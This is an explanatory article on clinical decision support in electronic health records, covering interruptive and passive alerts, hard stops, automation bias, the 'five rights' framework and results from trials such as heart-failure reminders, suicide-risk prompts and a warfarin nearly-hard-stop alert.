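# How clinical decision support can inform clinicians without replacing their judgment

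## What is clinical decision support, and what does it mean to preserve a clinician's judgment?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a specific patient. Most of it appears inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software hospitals and clinics use to keep patient data and place orders. Suppose a doctor admits a patient with asthma and orders propranolol, a heart drug that can tighten the airways. The software compares the order with the diagnoses on file, finds asthma, and shows a warning with two buttons, one that cancels the order and one that keeps it and prompts the doctor for a reason.

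The doctor may well cancel the order. But if the asthma entry is an old mistake and the patient needs the drug, the doctor keeps the order. This decision to go against the software's advice is called an override, and it can be right or wrong. The asthma warning is a common example and appears in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on which software of this kind it regulates as a medical device.

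The box is an interruptive alert because the doctor must answer or close it before continuing. It is also a soft stop because the doctor can dismiss it without anyone else's approval. A hard stop would block the order or allow it only with approval from a third party, such as a pharmacist. A passive display puts advice in the record without interrupting anyone's work, and a busy clinician may never notice it. The eCQI Resource Center's *Clinical decision support (CDS) alerts*, a US government glossary, makes a similar distinction, classifying rules and alerts as active CDS, and order sets (ready-made bundles of orders), data reports and note templates as passive.

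### The main kinds, and how many clinicians use them

Drug warnings usually follow explicit rules that people wrote in advance, such as "if the record lists this allergy and the order names that drug, show the warning." According to PSNet's *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a patient-safety primer, developers built the first CDS more than 40 years ago, and most existing systems use rules of this kind. Machine learning, in which a program derives its patterns from large sets of examples, is increasingly replacing them.

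A predictive score turns a patient's data into a probability, such as the risk of returning to hospital after discharge or of deteriorating on the ward. The probability can be taken at face value only if the score is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk should have the outcome. Image-reading AI marks a suspected nodule on a scan or proposes a category for a mammogram. The newest kind of decision support is the large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, which can read a written case and list possible diagnoses or comment on a treatment plan.

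The older kinds of decision support are close to universal in the United States. PSNet notes that by 2017, more than 90% of hospitals and 80% of clinics had an EHR with some form of it. AI has spread much faster than EHRs did. In October 2026, researchers published a study of about 950,000 US clinicians who had used OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers medical questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly users grew from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinical decisions, mostly about treatment and management, accounted for 51.9% of the questions, and diagnosis for 13.9%. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) points out that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. The study measured use and did not assess whether the answers were right or changed anyone's care.

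Surveys of physicians show more modest use of AI in diagnosis. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of respondents said they used at least one kind of AI in their practice. (The association's headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.) Much of this use is for paperwork, such as visit notes and billing codes, which is not decision support. Some 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis.

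### What counts as preserved judgment

US law offers one answer to what it means to preserve a clinician's judgment. The statute that the FDA guidance interprets exempts some CDS from regulation as a device, and one condition is that the software must let clinicians "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that clinicians do not rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA therefore recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software uses, how they built and validated it, and what is missing or unusual in the patient's record. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time for this review.

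That is a reasonable standard for what a developer should intend and supply, but a clinician can have all of it on the screen and still follow bad advice. A measurable definition has to be based on what clinicians do. A display preserves judgment to the extent that clinicians who use it can form a view of the case, check the advice, and reject it when it is wrong. Researchers can observe all three by asking for a diagnosis before the advice appears, logging whether the clinician opens the lab results or the drug reference, and counting how often the final decision is right when the advice is wrong.

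A formal right to override is much weaker, as an experiment with 120 Australian medical students shows. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave each student nine written patient scenarios, a list of drugs to prescribe for each, and a simulated prescribing system. Every list included one drug that was a dangerous error. In three scenarios, the system gave an alert only for that drug. In another three, it had no alerts, and the students knew this. In the last three, it gave no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one.

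The students could override any alert by typing a reason. Each alert linked to a standard drug reference, and students were told to double-check because the alerts had occasionally been wrong. Without the software, they missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of scenarios. They missed it in 8.3% when the software correctly flagged it and in 77.8% when the software failed to flag it. After a false alarm, they left out the safe drug in 64.3% of scenarios, compared with 7.4% without the software. In most scenarios where the software was wrong, being able to override it and check the drug reference did not prevent the error. The rates will differ on a ward, because the students had little prescribing experience and no real patients, and the software was wrong in half of the scenarios that used it.

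Clinicians who make little use of a system are not necessarily exercising their own judgment. A clinician who closes every alert unread has rejected the advice without weighing it. This is common where clinicians suffer from alert fatigue, a declining response to alerts after exposure to many of them. A clinician who nearly always agrees with an excellent system, on the other hand, may be judging very well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) argues that, in research on AI advice generally, the rate of agreement cannot show whether people were right to agree. The paper reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure this. Twenty of them recruited novices, so researchers have tested these measures on few experts of any kind.

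### Names for the ways it goes wrong

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. One way to fail at this is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Lyell and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where the user misses a problem because no alert appeared, and commission errors, where the user acts on a false alert. The opposite failure is under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. Lyell and colleagues also saw this in their experiment, when students overrode accurate alerts about dangerous drugs and gave reasons such as "patient usual dose".

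When the clinician's first answer is on record, a finer sorting becomes possible. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the cases where the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right:

| Who was right at first | The person keeps the first answer | The person switches to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| The AI | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

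This works only in a human-first workflow, where the clinician records an answer before seeing the AI's. In an AI-first workflow, the clinician sees the advice from the start, so nobody can know what that clinician would have thought without it. Researchers must then compare the results with those from clinicians, or cases, that had no advice.

Three measures from the evaluation of medical tests describe the software's own errors. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts given for patients who have the condition, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is.

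Suppose a hypothetical alert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% runs on 1,000 patients, of whom 20 are ill. It flags 16 of the ill patients and 98 of the 980 who are well, so its positive predictive value (PPV) is 14%. If 200 of the 1,000 were ill, the same software would produce 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, and the PPV would be 67%. With 20 ill patients, the software is right about 898 of the 1,000, counting the well patients it doesn't flag, so a vendor could correctly quote an accuracy of 90%. A nurse could also correctly complain that the alerts are usually wrong, because about six in seven are false.

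### A formula for the clinician's final accuracy

How often the clinician ends up with the right decision depends on the software's accuracy and on the clinician's response to it. A simple formula joins the two:

A = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here A is the clinician's final accuracy, p is how often the AI is right, a is the clinician's accuracy when the AI is right, and b is the clinician's accuracy when the AI is wrong. Under-reliance lowers a, and automation bias lowers b.

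A hypothetical hospital is choosing between two displays for the same AI. Display X is persuasive. Clinicians who use it are right 95% of the time when the AI is right, but only 30% of the time when the AI is wrong. Display Y makes clinicians more sceptical, and they are right 88% of the time when the AI is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong.

| How often the AI is right (p) | Final accuracy with X (a = 0.95, b = 0.30) | Final accuracy with Y (a = 0.88, b = 0.60) |
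|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| 0.81 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| 0.70 | 0.755 | 0.796 |

Compared with Y, X gains 0.07 when the AI is right and loses 0.30 when it is wrong. The two displays tie when 0.07 × p equals 0.30 × (1 − p), which puts p at 0.30/0.37, or about 0.81. X is better only when p is higher than that. A hospital that tested both displays while the AI was right nine times in ten would buy X. If the AI was then right only seven times in ten on the hospital's own patients, X would be the wrong choice, and a trial that had published only A would not reveal this. If the trial reports a and b separately, anyone can redo the calculation for a different p.

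Studies often don't measure over-reliance or under-reliance directly. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a line of work that only compares the joint accuracy of person and AI with that of the person alone. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, shows what average accuracy can hide. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly and very experienced readers 82.3%. When it was wrong, the figures were 19.8% and 45.5%. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestion was wrong, which a study with a flawless AI would have missed.

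The formula counts every error equally, even though one of the nine dangerous prescriptions in the student experiment was potentially lethal and three were only significant. It also treats a and b as fixed, but they may change. Lyell and colleagues point to earlier research in which highly accurate automation made automation bias more common. A clinician who has watched an AI succeed for months may therefore have a lower b than they had in the trial, so b needs to be measured again after the software improves.

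By the same arithmetic, giving a clinician the last word can make decisions less accurate. The clinician's review improves on the AI alone only if A is greater than p, that is, if the clinician corrects more errors than they introduce. Both imaginary displays meet this condition at p = 0.7, but neither does at p = 0.9, where the AI alone would score 0.90, compared with 0.885 with X and 0.852 with Y.

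Emanuel and colleagues argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026 that medicine is heading for this situation in several kinds of thinking work, including diagnosis and prescribing. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises their case. In one comparison, GPT-4 alone reached a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians using the same model reached 76%. Better models have since replaced GPT-4, so its score doesn't mark the limit of what AI can do. However, nearly all the data come from simulated tasks and vignette studies, in which clinicians judge written or pictured cases instead of treating patients. In live care, the exchange of information between model and user is a known point of failure. Two of the four authors also have commercial interests in autonomous care. Still, if clinicians' review lowers accuracy, preserving their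 judgment has to be justified on other grounds. Finding out whether it does requires counting the answers that review rescues and those it spoils.

*Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* explains that under CONSORT-AI, a guideline for reporting trials of AI, researchers should describe how people interacted with the system and analyse its errors. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, a 2025 review, examined six evaluations of such tools. Two had assessed how far clinicians and the computer agreed, and none had reported whether the AI's recommendations led to any errors.

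## What are the "five rights" of decision support, and do they work?

The best-known guide to designing decision support is the "CDS five rights". According to the CDS/PI Collaborative, a US group that promoted the framework in the 2010s, decision support improves care if it delivers the right information to the right people, in the right format, through the right channel and at the right point in the workflow.

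The framework comes from the physician Jerome Osheroff, who first presented it in talks in 2006 and published it in a 2009 guidebook on medication use. Levick and Osheroff (2014) explain in *A Clinical Decision Support Implementation Guide* that the framework builds on the five rights of medication, a checklist for giving the right patient the right drug at the right dose and time and by the right route.

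| Right | What the designer decides | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Information | What the advice states, and which patients trigger it | An incomplete drug list keeps a reminder from appearing for patients who need it |
| People | Whether a doctor, a nurse, a pharmacist or the patient receives it | A doctor covering for a colleague gets a reminder about long-term treatment and leaves it for the colleague |
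| Format | Whether it is an alert, a set of orders, a report or a reference link | The clinician needs to place one order and gets a menu of thirty |
| Channel | Whether it arrives in the EHR, in a patient portal or on paper | The advice sits in a separate program that nobody opens |
| Point in workflow | What event brings it up | A reminder to prescribe appears after the patient has gone home |

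An alert can come at the wrong moment even when the clinician is at the right screen. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) describes a pop-up that lists the approved uses of a powerful antibiotic. The pop-up concerns the public harm of overuse, but the doctor ordering the drug is trying to stop a very sick patient from getting worse.

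### A heart-failure reminder, before and after

Guidelines recommend one of three beta-blockers for people with heart failure whose ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat, is 40% or less: bisoprolol, carvedilol or metoprolol succinate. Many of these patients still don't receive one. Trinkley, Kroehl and colleagues (2021), in *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices With the Practical Robust Implementation and Sustainability Model*, compared two versions of a reminder to prescribe one. The generic version largely followed the specifications that the EHR vendor supplies to all its customers. The researchers consulted patients and clinicians on the redesigned version, and clinicians tried it out before launch.

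The generic reminder showed the latest ejection fraction and recommended a beta-blocker, but left out blood pressure and heart rate, which a clinician needs to know before starting a drug that lowers both. It also failed to appear for some patients who needed it because the vendor's drug lists were faulty. These included patients with an allergy to albuterol, an inhaled drug from a different class. The redesigned version used drug lists that the hospital had checked. It showed the last three blood pressure and heart rate readings, with abnormal values in red, and listed the levels that called for caution.

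The format also changed, although both versions interrupted the clinician. A button on the generic reminder opened an "express lane", a separate screen of drugs, lab tests, heart scans and follow-up visits. The redesigned version listed the three drugs and their starting doses in the box itself and had no "dismiss" button. The easiest response was to click "accept", which drafted an order for metoprolol succinate. The clinician could also choose "never appropriate" or "remind me later", or write a comment.

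The person, channel and timing were the same for both versions, which appeared in the EHR when a primary care clinician opened the patient's chart at a visit. That may not have been the best choice, because more than half of the patients had seen a cardiologist in the past year, and a primary care doctor might prefer to leave the drug to the specialist. An earlier trial, EPIC-HF, differed on all three. Its researchers sent patients a three-minute video and a one-page checklist a week, three days and one day before a cardiology visit. Doctors then prescribed more of the recommended treatment, according to the review *Digital Solutions to Optimize Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy Prescriptions in Heart Failure Patients* (2024).

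### What the trial found

Trinkley and colleagues randomly assigned 28 primary care clinics in a Colorado health system to one version or the other and ran both from March to August 2019.

| | Generic reminder | Redesigned reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 59 | 106 |
| Patients | 26 | 61 |
| Clinicians | 31 | 87 |
| Alerts "adopted" | 17 (29%) | 66 (62%) |
| Alerts that led to a prescription | 0 (0%) | 15 (14%) |

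The prescribing figures are more reliable than the adoption figures because the researchers checked them against patients' charts. An alert counted as "adopted" if the clinician did something other than dismiss it outright, such as choosing "remind me later". The redesigned version had no dismiss button, which biases the adoption comparison in its favour.

Later results give another reason to distrust adoption as a measure. The health system switched all 28 clinics to the redesigned reminder, and Trinkley, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Sustained Effect of Clinical Decision Support for Heart Failure*, followed them until March 2020. In the clinics that had used the redesign from the start, adoption rose from 62% to 91% of alerts while prescribing fell from 14% to 9%, perhaps because the patients who were easy to treat already had the drug by then. The follow-up also estimates, after adjustment,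 that the redesign raised prescribing by 26.1%. That is hard to reconcile with raw rates of 14% or lower, so the raw counts are a safer guide.

The trial was small because the researchers stopped it at 83 of a planned 784 patients, when an interim check showed that the generic reminder had not produced a single prescription. Their analysis also didn't account for the similar care that patients at the same clinic tend to get, and this omission can make a difference look more certain than it is. The redesign changed the information, the format and the triggering rules together, so the trial cannot show which change mattered.

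There was also no group without a reminder, but a larger trial, PROMPT-HF, did have one. *Digital Solutions* reports that 26% of patients whose doctors got a heart-failure alert were on more of the recommended drugs after 30 days, compared with 19% under usual care. This kind of alert can therefore help, but doctors add drugs for many patients without one.

### Which features predict success?

Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas (2005), in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, looked for features that predicted success in 70 randomised trials. Decision support significantly improved practice in 68% of the trials. Four of the 15 features independently predicted success: the advice appeared automatically, it recommended an action rather than only assessing the patient, it arrived when and where the clinician was deciding, and a computer produced it. Of the 32 systems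 with all four features, 30 succeeded. This seems to strongly support getting the format and timing right.

Eight years later, a larger analysis of 162 trials contradicted much of it. Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013), in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, found that neither automatic delivery nor advice at the time of care predicted success. Lobach (2013), who had co-written the 2005 review, concluded in an accompanying editorial, *The road to effective clinical decision support*, that the field still did not understand what makes decision support effective and that knowledge may even have gone backwards.

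Both analyses compared success rates across trials, between systems with a given feature and systems without it, but those systems also differed in many other ways. For example, Roshanov and colleagues found that advice inside charting or ordering software did worse than advice elsewhere. They suspect alert fatigue from the other alerts in that software, in which case the location itself may not be the problem.

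A better test keeps the rest of the system the same and adds or removes one feature. Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues (2018), in *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions with computerised clinical decision support*, collected 66 trials that made head-to-head comparisons. The three reviews line up like this:

| Feature | Kawamoto and colleagues | Roshanov and colleagues | Van de Velde and colleagues |
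|---|---|---|---|
| The advice appears automatically | 75% of systems succeeded with it, none without it | No significant link with success | Clinicians followed recommended practice 22 percentage points more often |
| The clinician must respond or give a reason for refusing | Success rate 41 points higher | Odds of success 11 times as high | Almost no difference |
| The advice is inside charting or ordering software | Success rate 37 points higher | Odds of success about a third as high | Not compared |

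Automatic delivery has the best support, but the 22 points are the median of just three trials, and Van de Velde and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low. They found almost no benefit from giving an explicit recommendation, one of the four features from 2005, though only a couple of trials had tested it.

These reviews mostly assess whether a system worked, but Kwan and colleagues estimated the size of the effect by pooling 122 trials with about 1.2 million patients. On average, decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients received that care, so decision support would bring the figure to about 45%, still less than half. In the 30 trials that measured clinical results, such as how many patients reached a blood pressure target, the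 median gain was 0.3 percentage points.

Results varied widely around the average. A quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 points or more, and one reported a gain of 62. Systems that let clinicians carry out the advice on the spot, as the redesigned heart-failure reminder did, gained 4.4 points more than systems that did not. Systems that required clinicians to give a reason for refusing advice gained an extra 4.8 points. But when the researchers analysed the predictors together, only care for children and low starting performance still predicted the size of the gain, and they explained very little of the variation. Kwan and colleagues conclude that achieving a worthwhile improvement is still largely trial and error. *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease*, a 2025 review, describes a tool that improved treatment for heart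 failure but not for an irregular heartbeat or high blood lipids in the same trial.

### What the framework leaves open

None of these studies tested the five rights as a whole. Trinkley and colleagues came closest, but they used a broader set of design practices and a separate implementation model. The framework is also hard to disprove, because if a reminder fails, its designers can always decide afterwards that the format or timing was wrong. The medication checklist has drawn a similar complaint. In *The Five Rights of Medication Administration*, a post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, the safety specialist Judy Smetzer calls the checklist's items "broadly stated goals" without instructions for reaching them. Osheroff's guidebooks contain detailed instructions and worksheets, so this criticism applies mainly to the five phrases on their own, which is how most people encounter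 them.

The five rights are least useful when two good aims conflict. With the redesigned reminder, two clinicians ordered a beta-blocker by accident. The pharmacy processed both prescriptions, but neither patient picked them up. Trinkley and colleagues left these out of the 15 successes, so about one order in eight was a mistake. They acknowledge that a different default would probably prevent such orders but might also reduce intended ones. A designer can't use "the right format" to decide how many accidental orders an extra intended one is worth, or "the right information" to decide how much detail to show. One clinician complained that the redesigned box "vomited on me", though most of those interviewed wanted the added detail.

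A more serious gap is that the framework assumes the advice is correct. The eCQI Resource Center's *CDS* page, which teaches the five rights, also states that CDS is "not intended to replace clinician judgment". Yet none of the five deals with how a clinician might recognise and reject bad advice. The trials have the same gap. The main measure in Kwan and colleagues' analysis is the share of patients who got the care the software recommended, so a justified override counts as a failure. In *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS) trials*, Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 106 trials and found that only four described software errors and only three monitored the software's performance over time.

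In the heart-failure trial, 10 of the 61 patients who triggered the redesigned reminder had an intolerance or contraindication to beta-blockers in their charts. Another check of the charts found two patients with a recorded allergy, whom the software should have excluded. Neither got a prescription. Overriding the reminder was probably right for some of these patients, but the trial doesn't report how often clinicians were right to refuse.

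A designer can read "the right information" broadly enough to cover this. The blood pressure and heart rate readings in the redesigned box let clinicians check the advice, and the comment field let them explain a refusal. But the box also made accepting the advice the easiest way out, which discouraged both checking and refusing. Roshanov and colleagues found that requiring reasons for refusing advice predicted success, but they warn of a similar danger, that some clinicians may accept bad advice to avoid typing an explanation.

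Osheroff widened the framework in 2019 to cover a whole learning health system, in which data from care feed back into the evidence and the guidance. This version was renamed the "LHS 5 Rights" in 2021. Such a system could expose bad advice over time, but the list still has no item about helping a clinician catch it at the bedside.

AI may improve the information without settling the other four choices. Kwan and colleagues predicted in 2020 that the modest effect of alerts would limit even the best algorithms that deliver their output through them. The ACT-HF trial could test this for the same kind of heart-failure reminder. Its design, *A Pragmatic Trial Evaluating the Impact of the Anumana Clinical Decision Support Tool* (2025), describes AI-enabled software that automatically reviews the chart and alerts clinicians to patients who are not on the best recommended treatment. The plan is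 to randomise up to 250 clinicians in two health systems to the software or to usual care. The main outcome is the change in patients' heart-failure drugs at 90 days, which does not distinguish clinicians who correctly reject an alert from those who ignore it.

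## Should an alert interrupt, block or wait to be noticed?

A hospital can often choose whether to deliver a piece of advice as a passive display, a soft stop or a hard stop. In most direct comparisons, clinicians followed the advice more often when it was harder to ignore. Far fewer studies have checked whether patients did better as a result, or whether clinicians were right when they refused the advice.

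### What the clinician sees and has to do

*Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* (Blecker, Pandya and colleagues, 2019) describes two versions of the same advice, built at NYU Langone Health, a medical centre in New York. Both recommended prescribing an ACE inhibitor, a drug that relaxes the blood vessels, for hospital patients with heart failure and a low ejection fraction.

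In the passive version, a link appears in a checklist at the side of the screen. The doctor can order blood tests and close the chart without clicking the link. The link opens a box showing the patient's latest blood pressure, kidney function and potassium, and the usual reasons for withholding the drug. The doctor can then order the drug, report a contraindication or dismiss the box.

In the soft-stop version, the same box opens by itself when the doctor starts to order the blood tests. The doctor has to respond to it before going on, but can do so by dismissing it.

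A doctor can't dismiss a hard stop, which usually guards against a dangerous or wasteful order. The software blocks the order, and the doctor must cancel it, change it or get someone else's approval. Some hard stops are just compulsory fields in a form.

Researchers don't use these labels consistently. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, for example, calls an alert a hard stop if the prescriber must respond before moving on, a definition that would include many of the soft stops described here.

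Blecker and colleagues watched 12 clinicians use both versions of the heart-failure advice on an invented patient. Seven didn't quickly notice the passive link, and the researchers had to point it out. The pop-up was easy to notice but annoying, and one clinician said of such alerts, "I just barely breeze right through it and just hit dismiss." Preferences varied partly with people's jobs. A second-year resident who went through every patient's checklist at the end of the day liked the link, while a first-year resident with a long list of tasks thought the pop-up would be a useful reminder.

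### The same advice with and without an interruption

Three studies compared an interruptive and a passive version of similar advice in real care:

| Advice | Design | What the researchers counted | Interruptive | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe an ACE inhibitor for heart failure | Odd or even record number decided the version; 958 hospital stays | Stays that ended with the patient on a recommended drug | 79.6% | 74.2% |
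| Assess the patient's suicide risk | Randomised trial; 596 clinic visits | Visits in which the clinician chose to assess | 42% | 4% |
| Isolate a patient who could spread an infection by contact | Before and after a switch to the passive version; 42 emergency physicians | Patients needing isolation whom physicians identified | 24% | 14% |

The heart-failure study tested the NYU advice on real patients. Allocation by record number is close to random, although anyone who knows the rule can predict which version a patient will get. The difference of 5.4 percentage points was on the border of statistical significance (p = 0.05). A median of 14 alerts appeared per hospital stay, and clinicians responded to 1.7% of the interruptive ones. One extra patient went home on a recommended drug for about every 19 stays, or roughly 260 pop-ups. That figure doesn't include any effect of those pop-ups on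 how clinicians treat other alerts.

The pop-up also increased explained refusals, and by more than it increased prompt orders. Clinicians reported a contraindication in 33.1% of stays with the pop-up and 11.3% with the passive link. They ordered an ACE inhibitor within 12 hours of an alert in 17.6% of stays with the pop-up and 10.3% with the link. If the contraindications were real, the pop-up made clinicians think about the drug and decide against it. But clinicians may also have reported contraindications because it was an easy way to close the pop-up.

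In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) found a much larger difference in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. At check-in, a statistical model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide in the next 30 days. If the risk was 2% or more, the EHR randomly chose a passive or an interruptive display for the visit. The passive display put the words "elevated suicide risk score" in a summary panel, and the clinician had to hover over them to open a box with the options. In the interruptive display, the box opened on its own and the panel showed the same warning.

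Clinicians clicked the option to assess the patient in 121 of 289 visits with the pop-up and in 12 of 307 with the passive display. When reviewers read the visit notes, they found a documented assessment for only 63 of the 121 and 11 of the 12. Documented assessments were still much more common with the pop-up, at 22% of visits compared with 4%. In the same clinics a year earlier, with neither display in use, the notes recorded an assessment in 8% of visits with similar patients. The comparison with the earlier year isn't randomised, but it gives no sign that the passive display was better than no display.

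The trial was too small to show whether either display prevented suicide attempts. The researchers found no record of suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days in either group, although the average predicted risk was about 3.4%. If the model had been well calibrated for these clinics, about 19 of the 561 patients would have attempted suicide in that time. The records may have missed some attempts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the predictions were too high. A neurologist who closed the box because the patient seemed at low risk may well have been right. But asking about suicide takes little time, so the prompt could be worthwhile even with a low PPV.

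The isolation study has a better measure of judgment, because an epidemiologist designed an objective standard for who needed isolating. *A Retrospective Analysis of Interruptive versus Non-interruptive Clinical Decision Support* (Pevnick, Li and colleagues, 2013) used that standard to compare emergency physicians' decisions before and after a hospital made its prompt passive. Even with the interruptive prompt, physicians missed about three-quarters of the patients who needed isolation. The study's figures measure only sensitivity, so they don't show how many patients the physicians isolated unnecessarily. With the passive prompt, physicians who had previously worked with the interruptive one did better than newcomers (14% sensitivity against 7%). They may have formed a habit while using the interruptive prompt, but the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

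### A passive design that did better

*Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* (2024) describes the opposite result at the University of Rochester's health system, which replaced a COVID pop-up. The pop-up displayed an instruction to order infection precautions when staff opened the chart of a patient who had reported at least one possible COVID symptom. It appeared about 8,200 times a week, more than any other interruptive alert in the system, yet only 23% of admitted patients with symptoms had the precautions ordered.

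The team first tried to fix the pop-up. They added a "Not on Care Team" button, but alerts increased, probably because the box came back whenever users outside the care team reopened the chart. They then required two symptoms instead of one, which cut alerts, but the share of symptomatic patients with precautions fell to 14%.

In March 2023, they removed the pop-up from the emergency, urgent care and inpatient areas and put the advice into the order form for COVID tests. If a doctor ordered the test and marked the patient as symptomatic, the form automatically added the precaution orders unless they were already in place. The share of patients with precautions rose to 61%, and alerts fell to about 1,450 a week. Precaution orders had come an average of 19.7 minutes after the test order, but after the change they came slightly before it.

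The new design was less intrusive than the pop-up, but two other differences probably mattered more. The pop-up relied on answers to screening questions and appeared as soon as the chart opened, whereas the new design acted just after the doctor had judged that the patient had symptoms. The new design also added precautions to the form, so a doctor who overlooked the addition still ordered them, while ignoring the pop-up left the patient without them. The result is therefore good evidence for well-timed defaults, but weaker evidence for notices that wait in a sidebar.

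The comparison has no control group, and vaccination and the spread of COVID were changing at the same time. The hospitals kept the pop-up in outpatient clinics, where staff needed to move possible COVID patients into a room quickly.

### What happens when the software blocks the order?

Powers and colleagues at Yale University reviewed 32 studies of hard stops. Four of these compared a hard stop with a soft stop, and the hard stop did better in three. In the fourth, which tested alerts for renewing orders to physically restrain patients, both formats did better than no alert, but neither did better than the other. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, which summarises the review, notes that only one of the four comparisons measured an effect on care delivery. In that study, the hard stop saved more money by preventing duplicate lab tests. No study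 compared how often patients came to harm with hard and soft stops.

Blocking what clinicians usually do can lead them to do something worse. When one hospital required clinicians to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template, some stopped using the template, and documentation did not improve. In another study, researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the threshold for a block. In a third, many clinicians completed a compulsory pain assessment in the fastest way they could, even when that made the record inaccurate. These workarounds can leave bad data in the chart, where the next clinician and other decision support tools may use it.

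A trial by Strom and colleagues at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia provides the clearest warning about hard stops. It tested an alert about prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Together the drugs can cause severe bleeding, and clinicians often override ordinary warnings about such combinations. The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians to either standard practice or a "nearly hard stop", which essentially prevented them from prescribing the two drugs together, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016).

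The trial began in August 2006. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reports that the clinicians placed 8,826 orders for one drug or the other, and 342 of these set off an alert. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. Clinicians gave that response to 57.2% of alerts in the nearly-hard-stop group and 13.5% in the control group.

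After six months, the university's review board, which protects research participants, stopped the trial. Four patients in the nearly-hard-stop group had needed one of the drugs immediately and had not received it in time. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the four was harmed by the delays, but the hospitals abandoned the alert.

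The four delays amount to more than 1% of the alerts in that group. The trial's main measure couldn't have revealed them, because giving up on the antibiotic counted as the desired response even when the patient urgently needed it. The warning was correct, since the two drugs do interact dangerously. But for some patients, going without one of them was the greater danger, and the block made it too hard for a doctor to act on that judgment.

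### When clinicians respond and patients don't benefit

A soft stop leaves the decision with the clinician, but it can still do harm. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up with 6,030 patients in six hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of the kidneys' ability to filter the blood. It causes no symptoms of its own, so doctors often miss it, but the software can detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product measured in blood tests.

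The EHR randomly assigned each patient to the alert or to usual care. In the alert group, a box reporting the kidney injury appeared whenever anyone who could place orders opened the chart. The box let them add the diagnosis to the problem list and linked to a set of low-risk tests. Clicking "agree" or "disagree" silenced the alert for that clinician for 48 hours. The ethics boards did not require patients' consent because the alert seemed so unlikely to affect their welfare.

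Clinicians recorded the diagnosis for 70.0% of patients in the alert group and 63.0% of those under usual care, and they ordered slightly more blood tests, urine tests and intravenous fluids for the alert group. But patients were no better off. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury.

In the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 15.6% of the alert group died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% of the usual-care group (59 deaths against 33; relative risk 1.82, 95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.72). In the four teaching hospitals, the relative risk was 0.89, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

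There are reasons to take the extra deaths seriously. The researchers had planned to compare hospitals before they turned on the alerts at the sites where harm later appeared, and the contrast between the two types of hospital was statistically strong (p = 0.001). But they thought of separating teaching from non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the results, and the differences in care they measured did not seem to explain the deaths. A 2024 meta-analysis, *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, notes that Wilson and colleagues considered the harm real and suggested several possible mechanisms, including unnecessary intravenous fluids. Across the studies it pooled, the alerts were unlikely to cut deaths by as much as 10%. They were associated with more dialysis and possibly with less worsening of the kidney injury.

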